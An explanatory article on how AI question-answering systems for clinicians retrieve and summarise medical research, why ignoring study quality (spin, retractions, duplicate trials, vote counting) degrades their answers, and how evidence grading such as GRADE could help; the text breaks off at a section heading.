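# Answering clinicians' questions from medical research: why ignoring study quality gives poor answers, and how sorting the evidence could help

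## How clinicians' questions are answered from medical research

Clinical question answering is the task of using published medical research to answer the questions health professionals face when deciding on a patient's care. Most of these questions are practical, such as whether to prescribe a drug and at what dose, whether a test is worth ordering, or whether a treatment that suits most people also suits someone with failing kidneys. Evidence-based medicine is the practice of answering them from the most rigorous research available, in preference to habit or one expert's opinion. A clinical question-answering system is software that does part of this work by taking a question in ordinary language, searching medical publications and writing an answer.

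Medical publications vary widely in the strength of their evidence. A description of one patient's recovery, a small trial with serious flaws and a careful review of forty trials can appear in the same database under similar keywords. People who review evidence by hand have spent decades developing methods to distinguish strong evidence from weak. The standard design for question-answering software includes none of these methods unless a developer adds them.

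### Clinicians' questions and where they take them

Primary care clinicians have at least one question for every two patients they see. They look for answers to only half of these questions, usually spending less than three minutes on each, and drop the rest because they lack time or believe that no answer exists. *What Would it Take to get Biomedical QA Systems into Practice?* (Kell, Marshall and colleagues, 2021) takes these figures from studies published in 2008 and 2014, well before the current AI systems.

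Three minutes is too short to read even one trial report closely, so clinicians take shortcuts. Many use Google, which ranks pages by criteria that have little to do with how rigorous or reliable the underlying research is. Many ask a colleague, commonly at least once a week, in what doctors call a "curbside consultation". This is convenient, but the advice can be inaccurate or incomplete, and it may be based more on opinion than on the literature.

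A short answer can also be correct but of little use. Kell and colleagues give the example of asking which antibiotic to use for a urinary tract infection. A system might reasonably reply "trimethoprim 200mg", but a doctor cannot act on that without knowing the patient's age and kidney function, and which bacteria resist the drug locally. The doctor also needs to know where the answer came from, because the same drug and dose could appear in a reliable source, such as a national guideline made by sound methods, or an unreliable one, such as an editorial giving one expert's idiosyncratic view.

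Much of this searching has since moved to AI. The most prominent product in the United States is OpenEvidence, a web-based tool for health professionals. A clinician types in a question or the details of a case and gets an answer with references. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, has said it is a search engine and not an "answer engine" because it provides sources with every query (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026, *OpenEvidence*).

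On 15 October 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published the first large study of how clinicians use the product, by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), the data covered about 271 million questions asked from January 2024 to June 2026 by 952,008 clinicians in the United States, more than half of them physicians. Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period. *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the average user also went from asking 18.0 questions a month to 39.5, or roughly two per working day. At the older rate, a family doctor who sees twenty patients a day would have ten questions and pursue five, so even regular users probably bring only some of their questions to the system.

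Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% of physicians' questions to an AI system concerned clinical decisions, including 33.1% on treatment and management and 13.9% on diagnosis. The share of questions outside the physician's own specialty ranged from 35% among oncologists to 88% among emergency physicians, so doctors often consult the system where they are least able to spot a wrong answer. Jeannot (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, points out that most published tests of such systems have concentrated on diagnosis and licensing-exam questions, which leaves the most common use the least examined.

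These figures all describe use. Patel and colleagues did not check whether the answers were right or whether they helped patients. A language model sorted the questions by purpose, so the percentages include any errors it made. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the platform. An accompanying editorial by Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross warned that a citation does not validate an answer, since the system may have misinterpreted the source or applied it to the wrong sort of patient.

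Survey results suggest that the habit extends well beyond one company's customers. For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association (AMA) questioned 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Over 80% said they used AI professionally, and nearly 40% said they used it for summaries of research and standards of care, 26 percentage points more than in 2024. The AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* ranks this as the top use. These figures are self-reported, and physicians who answer a survey about AI may not be typical. Access is also getting easier. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 OpenEvidence began offering US hospitals free system-wide deployment within their electronic health records.

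### What each kind of study can show

Answering a question about treatment means comparing what would happen to the patient with the drug and without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same person, so researchers compare groups of people. Study types differ mainly in how fair that comparison is.

A case report describes one patient, and a case series describes several. They often give the first sign of a new disease or an unexpected side effect. They cannot show that a treatment works, because the patients might have recovered anyway and there is no comparison group. Journals are also more likely to publish a report of a surprising recovery than one of an ordinary treatment failure.

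Observational studies have a comparison group, but the researchers do not decide who gets which treatment. In a cohort study, they follow people who take a drug and people who do not, and count what happens to each group. In a case-control study, they start with people who have a disease and similar people who do not, and find out what each group took or did beforehand. With large databases, such studies can cover hundreds of thousands of people over many years, so they can detect rare or late harms that a trial would miss. Their weakness is confounding, where the groups differ in some other way that also affects the result. If doctors give a new heart drug mainly to their fitter patients, those patients will live longer whether or not the drug works. Statisticians can adjust for differences that were recorded, but they can do much less about those that were not.

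A randomized trial removes that problem by assigning treatments at random. With enough patients, the groups start out alike, even in ways that no one measured. A later difference larger than chance would explain must then come from the treatment or from a flaw in how the researchers ran the trial. Such flaws are common enough to matter. Patients drop out, doctors guess who is getting the real drug, and investigators report the outcome that came out best. Even a sound trial may not fit the question, for instance because it excluded people over 75 or ended after twelve weeks. Few trials are large enough to detect a harm that affects one patient in ten thousand.

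In a systematic review, researchers use a stated method to gather all the studies on a question, appraise them and combine their findings. This protects against picking only the trial that suits an argument. But if the trials are biased, their combined result will be biased too, however precise it is. A systematic review also goes out of date when new trials appear. An ordinary or "narrative" review has no stated method for choosing its studies, so it depends on its author's judgement. A clinical guideline goes further and recommends what to do. A good one starts from systematic reviews and also takes into account cost, local resources and what patients want.

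The familiar evidence hierarchy ranks studies by type. *PubMed and Beyond*, a survey of medical search tools (Jin, Leaman and Lu, 2023), puts systematic reviews above randomized trials and randomized trials above individual case reports. This ranking is only a fair first guess at a study's reliability. A badly run trial can mislead more than a careful cohort study, and a trial may be the wrong place to look for evidence on rare side effects, so reviewers consider more than a study's type.

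### How reviewers combine the evidence by hand

Evidence synthesis begins with a precise question. Reviewers usually write it in the PICO form, which names the population, intervention, comparison and outcome. Jin and colleagues give the example of whether remdesivir, compared with placebo, reduces in-hospital deaths among patients with COVID-19. Reviewers later use each element to judge whether a study is relevant. Even a well-conducted trial would not be relevant to this question if it measured only how fast fever fell.

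Reviewers next try to find every relevant study. In 2023 PubMed, the search engine of the US National Library of Medicine, held nearly 36 million articles and was growing by more than a million a year. A typical query returned hundreds to thousands of articles, and users seldom opened any past the first twenty, but reviewers have to go through the rest too. They also search other databases and public trial registers, because a trial with a disappointing result is less likely to be published in a journal, so a synthesis of journal articles alone tends to make treatments look better than they are.

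Two people then screen the results independently. They read titles and abstracts first, then full papers, and keep only the studies that meet criteria they set in advance. Jin and colleagues call this manual screening extremely time-consuming, and it is a large part of why a clinician with three minutes cannot answer a question this way.

Next the reviewers appraise each remaining study for risk of bias. For a randomized trial, they check how the investigators generated the random sequence and whether anyone could foresee the next assignment. They also check who knew which treatment a patient was getting, how many patients were lost to follow-up, and whether the published outcomes match the planned ones. Most of this information is in the methods section, the trial's protocol or its registry entry, and little of it is in the abstract.

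Suppose three trials remain after these steps, each comparing a new drug with placebo in adults hospitalized with pneumonia. The outcome is death within 30 days. The drug and the numbers are invented.

| Trial | Deaths with the drug | Deaths with placebo | Difference in risk | Weight in the pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | −2.0 points | 67% |
| B | 15 of 250 | 25 of 250 | −4.0 points | 19% |
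| C | 25 of 250 | 30 of 250 | −2.0 points | 14% |

To pool them in a meta-analysis, the reviewers take a weighted average. In the simplest method each trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone could have shifted the result, so large trials with many events count for more. With *d* for a trial's difference in risk and *w* for its weight, the pooled effect is the sum of all *w* × *d* divided by the sum of all *w*. Here it comes to −2.4 percentage points, or 24 fewer deaths for every 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 44 fewer to 3 fewer. None of the three trials could rule out "no effect" when taken alone, while the three together can. (Where trials disagree by more than chance would explain, reviewers use a "random-effects" version of the calculation, which usually widens the interval.)

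The interval measures only random error, and the number 24 doesn't show whether the trials were any good. To judge that, most reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations). An informal group of methodologists and clinicians began work on it in 2000 to replace a confusing collection of rival grading systems. More than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*.

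GRADE rates the certainty of a body of evidence, meaning all the studies on one outcome. *What is GRADE?*, a BMJ Best Practice guide by Reed Siemieniuk and Gordon Guyatt, describes four levels of certainty. High certainty means reviewers are very confident that the true effect is similar to the estimate, and moderate means they think it is probably close. At low certainty the true effect might be markedly different from the estimate, and at very low it probably is. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, while observational evidence starts at low because adjustment cannot fully remove confounding. Reviewers then consider five possible reasons to lower the rating, each by one or two levels.

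The pneumonia evidence comes from randomized trials, so its rating starts at high. The first reason for lowering the rating is risk of bias. Suppose the doctors in trial A could work out which treatment the next patient would get, and may have steered sicker patients towards placebo. Because trial A supplies two thirds of the weight, the reviewers lower the rating one level, to moderate.

Reviewers next assess imprecision by asking whether a clinician would decide differently at one end of the confidence interval than at the other. If the drug is expensive or sometimes damages the liver, saving 44 lives per 1,000 would easily justify using it, but saving 3 might not. Reviewers therefore lower the rating by another level, to low.

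The other three reasons do not apply here. Inconsistency means that the studies disagree, but these three trials found effects in the same direction, with intervals that overlap widely. Indirectness means that the patients, treatment or outcome differ from those in the question. A common form is a surrogate outcome, such as a blood test used in place of survival, but these trials counted deaths among the right patients. Publication bias is the hardest to judge because it concerns unpublished studies. If the registers list no completed but unpublished trials, the reviewers may reasonably leave the rating unchanged.

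The reviewers therefore have low certainty that the drug saves about 24 lives per 1,000. A second team might decide not to lower the rating for trial A's flaws, and so rate the certainty as moderate. GRADE lets readers see such judgements, but reviewers still have to make them. Each rating applies to a single outcome, so the same three trials might give high certainty that the drug causes nausea. For an overall rating, reviewers usually take the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision.

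Ratings can also go up, though rarely, and mostly for observational evidence. One reason is a very large effect, which confounding is unlikely to explain entirely. Another is a dose-response gradient, where people who take more of the drug show more of the effect. The third is confounding that would make the effect look smaller. For example, if the patients who got the drug were sicker to begin with and still did better, the real benefit is probably larger than the measured one.

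Guideline panels take the last step, turning the evidence into a recommendation. In GRADE, a recommendation is for or against a treatment, and either strong or weak (some panels say "conditional"). A strong recommendation implies that all or almost all informed people would make the same choice, while a weak one implies that their choices would differ, so the doctor needs to talk through the options with the patient. Low certainty makes a weak recommendation more likely, as do high costs, a close balance between benefits and harms, and wide variation in what patients value. For the pneumonia drug, a panel would most likely make a weak recommendation in favour.

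### How software answers the same question

Clinical question-answering systems usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system finds passages that match the question and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Retrieval is meant to base the answer on real publications that a reader can open, rather than on what the model retained from its training.

A developer first collects the papers and splits them into passages, typically of a few hundred words, because short passages are easier to match to a question and to fit into the model's input. The collection often has only a paper's abstract, since publishers keep many full texts behind a paywall. When it has the full text, splitting the paper separates a trial's results from the methods section that would reveal its flaws.

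A second model, the encoder, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Its developers trained it to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. A passage about "heart attack" therefore gets a vector similar to that of a passage about "myocardial infarction", even though the two terms share no words. The program stores all the vectors in an index.

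When a clinician asks a question, the encoder turns the question into a vector too, and the program ranks the passages by how closely their vectors point in the same direction. The common measure is cosine similarity. For a question vector *q* and a passage vector *p* it is

(*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| × |*p*|)

where the top is the sum of the products of matching numbers and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A toy case with only two numbers per vector shows what goes into the ranking. Let the question "Does this drug prevent death in pneumonia?" have the vector (3, 4). A case report about one pneumonia patient who survived on the drug has (4, 3), and a systematic review of the drug has (12, 5). The case report scores 24/25, or 0.96. The review scores 56/65, or 0.86, and comes second. This could easily happen with real texts, since a case report tells the story of one patient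 in much the words a doctor would use, while a review may spend its sentences on search strategies and heterogeneity.

Finally, the program gives the language model the question and the top few passages, perhaps ten, with an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. The model writes a fluent paragraph with references. Many systems add refinements, such as combining the vector search with ordinary keyword matching, using another model to reorder the top results, or having the language model run several searches in a row and rephrase the query each time. These mostly improve how well the passages match the question.

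None of these steps uses study quality. The system cuts text by length, encodes its meaning and ranks passages by the angle between two vectors. The language model might give less weight to a passage containing the words "case report", and a strong model has often learned a good deal about study design, but the procedure does not require it to use that knowledge, and the passage may not contain the words. Kell and colleagues argued that a system of this kind, which draws answers from undifferentiated literature, "treating all studies as equally reliable", will be considerably less useful to clinicians. They supported this with reasoning and examples, and said that their criteria still needed testing in practice.

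A developer can add a quality step at almost any point. The simplest is a filter that removes case reports and editorials before the search begins. PubMed's Clinical Queries have long done something similar by restricting results to clinically relevant studies, and since 2020 its default ranking has counted an article's type among several signals, including its age and how often people use it. A developer can also raise the scores of trials and reviews during ranking, instruct the language model to weigh passages by study design, or leave the answer unchanged and show a rating next to it. Pennic (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* that OpenEvidence added such a display, called EvidenceGrade, in July 2026, and that it uses the GRADE framework to assess the literature in real time. A full GRADE rating is hard for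 software of this kind to produce, because it covers all the studies on an outcome together, and a RAG system normally has only the few passages that best matched the wording of the question.

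## What goes wrong when a search ignores the quality of studies

Errors can enter a RAG system's answer at every step, from ranking passages to writing the final summary. Some occur because the search returns the wrong papers. Others would occur even with a perfect search, because the papers on a topic can themselves mislead and the standard pipeline doesn't account for that.

### Passages that match the wording of the question

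A passage can closely resemble a question without answering it. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested how often this misleads retrievers, the programs that encode and rank passages. In tests on documents about general facts, retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were short, repeated the names in the question or had the matching words near the start, whether or not they contained the answer. When a document without the answer combined several of these features, the retrievers preferred the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. Language models given the top-ranked documents performed 34% worse than models given no documents.

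These preferences would further favor case reports, which already have an advantage over systematic reviews because they are short and often repeat the names of the drug and the disease. The experiments did not include medical papers, so the size of the effect in medicine is uncertain, but it probably puts the more reliable kinds of study at a disadvantage.

Retrievers also carry over associations from their training. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) compared passages that differed only in the answer they named. Across eight retrievers, passages tended to rank higher when they named the answer that the retriever's underlying model scored as more likely, even if they stated the wrong relation between that answer and the subject of the question. This study also used general facts. If the same holds for drugs, a search on how to treat a condition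 will tend to return passages about the long-established drug ahead of passages about a newer one with better trials.

### Few of the passages are relevant

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed measurement of what medical RAG retrieves. The study used 200 questions, half from patients' online consultations and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the researchers listed "must-have statements", the facts that an adequate answer needs. They used a typical pipeline, in which an encoder trained on PubMed searches ranked passages from PubMed, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia, and the top 16 went to the language model. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B each answered every question with and without the passages.

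Nine medical students then compared the passages with the must-have statements. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged the answers without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval. Together they made 80,482 judgements.

A passage counted as relevant if it even partly supported one must-have statement. By this lenient test, only 21.8% of the passages were relevant, or an average of three to four of the 16 for each question. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the passages for a question covered an average of 40.7% of the facts the answer needed.

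The models made poor use of the relevant passages they did get. GPT-4o cited about half of them and Llama about a quarter, and more than half of the retrieved passages each model cited were irrelevant. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers free of factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0%. Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%, a difference of only two answers in 200. The share of answers containing every must-have fact also fell, by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4o and 2.0 for Llama.

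In one of the errors, GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen. This matched the dose in a study it cited, but that study measured how the body processes the drug and did not address which dose is safe. In another, the question was whether poison ivy is contagious, and the retriever returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy. Llama included some of this material in its answer. Retrieval also led the models to leave out facts they already knew. With retrieval, Llama covered 39.4% of the needed facts that the passages did not support, compared with 46.7% without retrieval.

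These results are limited because the judges agreed only moderately on what was factual and both models date from 2024. But ordinary retrieval also hurt a stronger model, lowering GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.0 percentage points on published case puzzles from *JAMA*. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already contain most of the information in the passages, so the passages add little, while irrelevant ones can still cause errors.

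The judges did not consider study quality when they rated 21.8% of the passages as relevant. They counted a relevant passage from a case report the same as one from a large trial, so the share of passages that were both relevant and sound was at most 21.8%.

(Invented references are a separate problem. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*, asked five free chatbots for 2,000 references in 2025, and 47.8% of the references failed every check. Confirming that a paper exists is necessary, but it tells a clinician nothing about how good the paper is.)

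### One trial can fill several places, and others are missing

Ten relevant passages may all be based on one trial. A single trial can produce a conference abstract, a main paper, a paper on older patients and a five-year follow-up, and reviews and editorials then repeat its result. A search can return all of these, and a language model may treat them as independent confirmation.

In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models the same 160 words of evidence for one side of a disputed question, either as a single record or split into four. Splitting the evidence raised the probability that the models assigned to that side's answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. The effect remained when the researchers matched the two versions for length and layout. The questions were not medical, and larger models may be less sensitive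 to splitting.

The opposite mistake, treating separate sources as duplicates, also does harm. When the researchers merged four separate sources into one record, the side those sources supported lost 9 to 32 points, so careless removal of duplicates can hide real agreement between independent trials. Liu and colleagues also proved that no program can always sort records correctly from their text alone, because the same text could come from one source or from two. For trials, the practical solution is to use the registration number, which is the same in every paper that reports a given trial.

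The collection also lacks papers it should contain. Publishing incentives reward positive findings, a pressure that *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes as well documented. To calculate how this can affect a search, we need a measure of a drug's effect. Researchers often use the risk ratio, which is the risk of the outcome with the drug divided by the risk without it. If the outcome is death, a ratio of 0.70 means 30% fewer deaths, and 1.00 means no difference. Analysts typically work with the logarithm of the ratio, which is zero when there is no difference (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024, *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*).

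Suppose a drug does nothing, and many teams test it in small trials where the standard error of the log risk ratio for death is 0.17. A result is statistically significant if the log risk ratio is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Here that is 1.96 × 0.17 = 0.33, so a trial shows a significant benefit only if its risk ratio is below 0.72. About one trial in 40 will do so by chance. If journals published only those trials, every study in a search would show the drug cutting deaths by at least 28%, and the average reduction would be about a third. In a large trial with a standard error of 0.04, a risk ratio of 0.92 would be significant, so chance findings would exaggerate the benefit far less.

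Real journals publish some trials with disappointing results, so the distortion is milder but in the same direction. A retriever cannot correct it by ranking the published papers differently.

### Abstracts that oversell the result

Even when a disappointing trial reaches a journal, its abstract may make it sound like a success. Researchers call reporting that overstates a treatment's benefit "spin." An abstract might stress a subgroup in which the treatment did better, or play down the harms. Yun and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which about 60% of abstracts contained spin when the trial's main result was not statistically significant. Spin is a particular danger for question-answering systems because many hold only the abstract.

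To test whether spin misleads language models, Yun and colleagues reused 30 abstracts of cancer trials from an earlier experiment on human experts. None of the trials had shown a significant benefit on its main outcomes, and all the abstracts contained spin. The earlier researchers had written a neutral version of each abstract, of about the same length, and had replaced the treatments' names with "treatment A" and "comparator B". Yun's team asked 22 models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely treatment A was to benefit patients.

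The clinicians and cancer researchers in the earlier experiment had rated the treatment 0.71 points higher when the abstract contained spin. The models rated it 3.38 points higher on average, and all 22 were more susceptible than the experts. One pair of abstracts described a trial that added a new procedure to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. Across all patients, the trial found disease in 21.8% of women who had the procedure and 19.9% of those who did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. The original abstract emphasized women with mildly abnormal test results and concluded that the procedure gave "a clinically meaningful increase" in detection. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit 7 based on that abstract and 3 based on the neutral one.

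Many of the models could identify spin when asked to. Their accuracy averaged 67%, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. But even models that were good at spotting it gave inflated ratings when asked only about the benefit. Spin also carried over into the plain-language summaries the models wrote.

Prompting a model to decide whether the abstract contained spin before rating the benefit reduced the average gap from 3.38 points to 1.14. For the colposcopy trial, GPT-4o Mini's two scores became 4 and 2. The prompt helped less in a second test on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, where the starting gap was 1.99 points. That test is weaker evidence than the first because GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions and no human experts took part. All 22 models are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The finding most likely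 to last is that a model may detect a flaw but not allow for it unless prompted to.

### Retracted papers stay in circulation

Journals retract papers that turn out to be seriously wrong or dishonest, but copies remain in archives and in the text that language models learn from. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested whether models can recognise retracted papers from memory. He chose 161 papers, from various fields, that had drawn wide attention online. All had been retracted before October 2023, so the models had a good chance of having learned about the retractions.

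Thelwall gave three open models, without internet access, the titles and abstracts of retracted papers and asked whether each paper had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B wrongly said no for 82% of them, Gemma 3 27B for 84% and DeepSeek R1 for 88%. When a model answered correctly, its explanation was usually wrong in some detail. In a comparison set of 34,070 articles, the models read the full text and wrongly reported a retraction only 55 times, or about once in every 900 usable answers.

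These figures apply only to models working from memory, since a model with web access could look up a paper's status. But a RAG system that supplies old passages without their retraction status puts a model in the same position. In many of the wrong answers, the models' stated reason was that nothing in the text mentioned a retraction. Three articles in the comparison set happened to have the word "RETRACTED" in their titles. When the models had the full text of these articles, they gave the right answer in eight of nine attempts, so they can evidently use the information when they are given it.

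Thelwall also asked the models whether ordinary published papers contained "clear errors" in their methods. The answer was yes for 86% to 99% of papers in the journal *Healthcare*, depending on the model. When he checked 30 articles by hand, he found that some of the supposed errors were not errors, others were trivial and only two were plausible. Simply asking a model to find faults therefore does little to separate weak papers from strong ones. Checking for retractions also misses fabricated trials that nobody has exposed yet.

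### Counting papers instead of weighing them

In the last step, the language model has to turn its passages into a paragraph, and an easy way to do this is to report what most of them found. Reviewers call this vote counting. McKenzie and Brennan (2019), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the standard handbook for systematic reviewers, call vote counting based on statistical significance "unacceptable". Vote counting gives a careless trial of 50 patients the same weight as a careful trial of 20,000.

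Language models can make a similar mistake. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting tables of invented facts, one attributed to a government agency and the other to a social media user. The models tended to choose the government's version, but all 13 switched when the social media user's table appeared twice, even though the second copy added no new information. Naming two different users above a single table had little effect, so the models were responding to repeated text rather than the number of sources. Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect of repetition, but usually didn't restore their original preference. The models had to choose between two options immediately, and a model that reasons step by step might do better.

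In an invented example, four small studies of a drug each find a risk ratio for death of 0.70, with a standard error of 0.17 on the log scale. All four are seriously flawed because doctors steered sicker patients into the comparison group. One large, sound trial finds a risk ratio of 1.00, with a standard error of 0.04. Each small study is statistically significant on its own, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.98, so a vote count favors the drug four to one.

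Pooling looks more rigorous. As before, each study's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error:

- Each small study: log of 0.70 = −0.357, weight = 1/0.17² = 34.6, so 138.4 for all four
- The large trial: log of 1.00 = 0, weight = 1/0.04² = 625

Fixed-effect pooling assumes that every study estimates the same true effect. The pooled log ratio is (138.4 × −0.357 + 625 × 0) / 763.4 = −0.065, which gives a risk ratio of 0.94. Its standard error is 1/√763.4 = 0.036, so the 95% interval is 0.87 to 1.01. The sound trial has 82% of the weight, but the flawed studies still shift the result towards a benefit.

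These studies disagree by more than chance would explain, so many analysts would choose a random-effects model. As Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, explain, it assumes that the true effect varies from study to study around an average. The common method first measures the disagreement, by multiplying each study's weight by its squared distance from the pooled result and adding these up:

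*Q* = 138.4 × (−0.357 + 0.065)² + 625 × (0 + 0.065)² = 14.4

With five studies, chance alone would give about 4. The excess, divided by a scaling factor that depends on the weights (245.4 here), gives the variance between studies: (14.4 − 4) / 245.4 = 0.0424. The analyst adds this to every study's own variance and calculates the weights again:

- Each small study: 1/(0.17² + 0.0424) = 14.0, so 56.1 for all four
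- The large trial: 1/(0.04² + 0.0424) = 22.7

The pooled log ratio is now (56.1 × −0.357) / 78.8 = −0.254, which is a risk ratio of 0.78, with an interval from 0.62 to 0.97. The large trial's share of the weight has dropped from 82% to 29%. Suppose that 100 in every 1,000 patients would die without the drug.

| Method | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Deaths apparently prevented per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
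| Counting papers | None; four to one in favour | No estimate |
| Fixed-effect pooling | 0.94 (0.87 to 1.01) | 6 |
| Random-effects pooling | 0.78 (0.62 to 0.97) | 22 |
| The sound trial alone | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.08) | 0 |

Random-effects pooling, the more cautious statistical method, gives the more misleading answer. BCcampus' *Results of the meta-analysis* warns that it can pull a result towards small trials in this way, and adds that "statistical analysis cannot fix poor data". A careful analyst would notice that the 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect would fall in a new setting, runs from about 0.4 to 1.6. This range shows that the studies disagree, but not which of them to believe.

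More data of the same kind would make the answer worse. Cochrane, the organisation behind the reviewers' handbook, distinguishes imprecision, which is random error, from bias, which would make the average result wrong even if the same study were repeated many times. Pooling studies tends to cancel out random errors but not a bias the studies share. With 40 of the flawed studies instead of four, even fixed-effect pooling would give 0.78, with a narrow interval of 0.75 to 0.82. Counting duplicate papers as separate studies has a related effect. If the four small "studies" were really four papers about one study, counting it once would move the fixed-effect result from 0.94 to 0.98.

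The right answer depends on facts that are not in the calculation. Suppose the small studies had been sound and had enrolled sicker patients whom the drug does help. The numbers would be the same, but 1.00 would be the wrong answer for those patients. Someone has to read how each study was done before deciding whether to pool all five, leave some out or report two groups separately. Deeks and colleagues recommend sensitivity analyses, which repeat the calculation under different choices to see whether the result holds, and in this example it would not.

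### What a better search can fix

A better search can bring back more relevant passages. Kim and colleagues had the model draft an answer to use as the search query, and they trained a small model on their judges' labels to filter out irrelevant passages. On exam-style questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.6 points higher with both changes than without retrieval, while ordinary retrieval had added 2.1 points. Stronger models gained less. GPT-4o improved by 0.5 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.4 still scored 1.0 point lower than it did without retrieval. In a small follow-up, 36.3% of the passages that Llama cited were still irrelevant.

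Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, reported less encouraging results from tests of five open models on ten sets of health questions with four search methods. Retrieval typically changed scores by only one or two points, and the source of the passages hardly mattered. Averaged over seven sets of open-ended questions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.91 with PubMed abstracts and 13.90 with posts from Yahoo Answers, a public forum where anyone could reply. The researchers conclude that the models make weak use of the evidence they receive. The scoring method may partly explain the results, because it measured word overlap with a reference answer, and a well-supported answer can share few words with the reference. In either case, tests of this kind give developers little reason to prefer good sources over bad ones.

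Even a perfect search would return all five papers in the pooling example, because they are all about the right drug and the right outcome. So the objection that Kell and colleagues raised in 2021 to undifferentiated literature still applies to systems with much better retrievers.

| Failure | Would better retrieval cure it? | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by wording | Largely | Ranking by whether a passage answers the question |
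| Irrelevant passages | Partly | A model that ignores those that remain |
| Several papers on one trial | Mostly, by matching registration numbers | A check on which papers share patients |
| Retracted papers | Mostly, by checking a current list of retractions | New calculations for reviews that included them |
| Unpublished trials | Partly, by searching trial registers | A judgement of how far missing results could change the answer |
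| Spin | No, though full texts help | Comparing the conclusion with the result for the planned main outcome |
| Flawed studies | No | Appraising the risk of bias |
| Counting papers | No | Weighing studies by size and soundness |

Curing the last three failures takes each study's numbers and methods, and a collection of abstracts lacks most of the methods.

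## Clinical questions that have no single right answer

Carefully appraising every study doesn't guarantee an answer. Sound studies may conflict, there may be no relevant study, and good evidence can favor different treatments for different patients. In 2021, Kell and colleagues argued against drawing answers from undifferentiated literature, partly because "there is often no definitive 'correct' answer to a query" and clinicians need an overview of the best evidence available.

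For some questions, a system can find the right answer even in a weak paper. A case report and a textbook, for example, will name the same virus as the cause of infectious mononucleosis. But weak papers can make an overview wrong, because its conclusion depends on which papers it includes and how much weight it gives each one.

### Six criteria for a usable system

Kell and colleagues proposed six criteria for a system that clinicians could trust and act on:

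1. It takes its answers from reliable sources, ranking rigorous guidelines and systematic reviews above case studies and observational research.
2. It offers guidance on what to do, since many clinicians' questions begin "Should I ...?", and it attributes that guidance to a named source.
3. Its guidance suits the place where the clinician works, including the drugs, tests and funding available there.
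4. It gives enough of the reasoning for the clinician to check the answer, usually a paragraph from the source and not just a phrase.
5. It deals with conflicting evidence by putting the better evidence first. If the sources are equally relevant and reliable, it shows the clinician the conflict.
6. It communicates uncertainty, and where appropriate it gives no recommendation because the evidence is absent, weak or in conflict.

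The second and sixth criteria can conflict, because a system that always offers guidance will sometimes go beyond the evidence, but if it abstains at every sign of doubt it will give little guidance. Kell and colleagues did not set a threshold for when to abstain. The right threshold depends largely on why the question has no single answer.

### Reviews that disagree

Their example of a conflict is the question "Should spinal manipulations be used to treat headaches?" They found three publications on it from 2011. A review of trials on cervicogenic headache, which originates in the neck, found mixed results and concluded that the treatment's value was uncertain. The only trial that accounted for placebo effects had not shown a benefit. A review on migraine concluded that better trials were needed before firm conclusions could be drawn. A guideline on chiropractic treatment concluded that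 manipulation improves migraine and cervicogenic headache, but found the evidence on tension-type headache equivocal.

A system that answered from whichever of these publications best matched the question could give a confident "yes" or a cautious "unclear", depending on the clinician's wording. Kell and colleagues sketched a system that instead lists all three with links and gives no recommendation. They added that an ideal system would compare their methods and put the most rigorous publication first.

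That comparison might make the list unnecessary. Patients usually know whether someone has manipulated their spine, and expecting relief can change how much pain they report, so the trial that accounted for placebo effects deserves extra weight. A good answer would separate the types of headache, give that trial's result first for cervicogenic headache, and explain why the chiropractic guideline is more favorable. Abstaining is right if equally rigorous sources still disagree about the same patients and the same outcome.

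### Questions that nobody has studied

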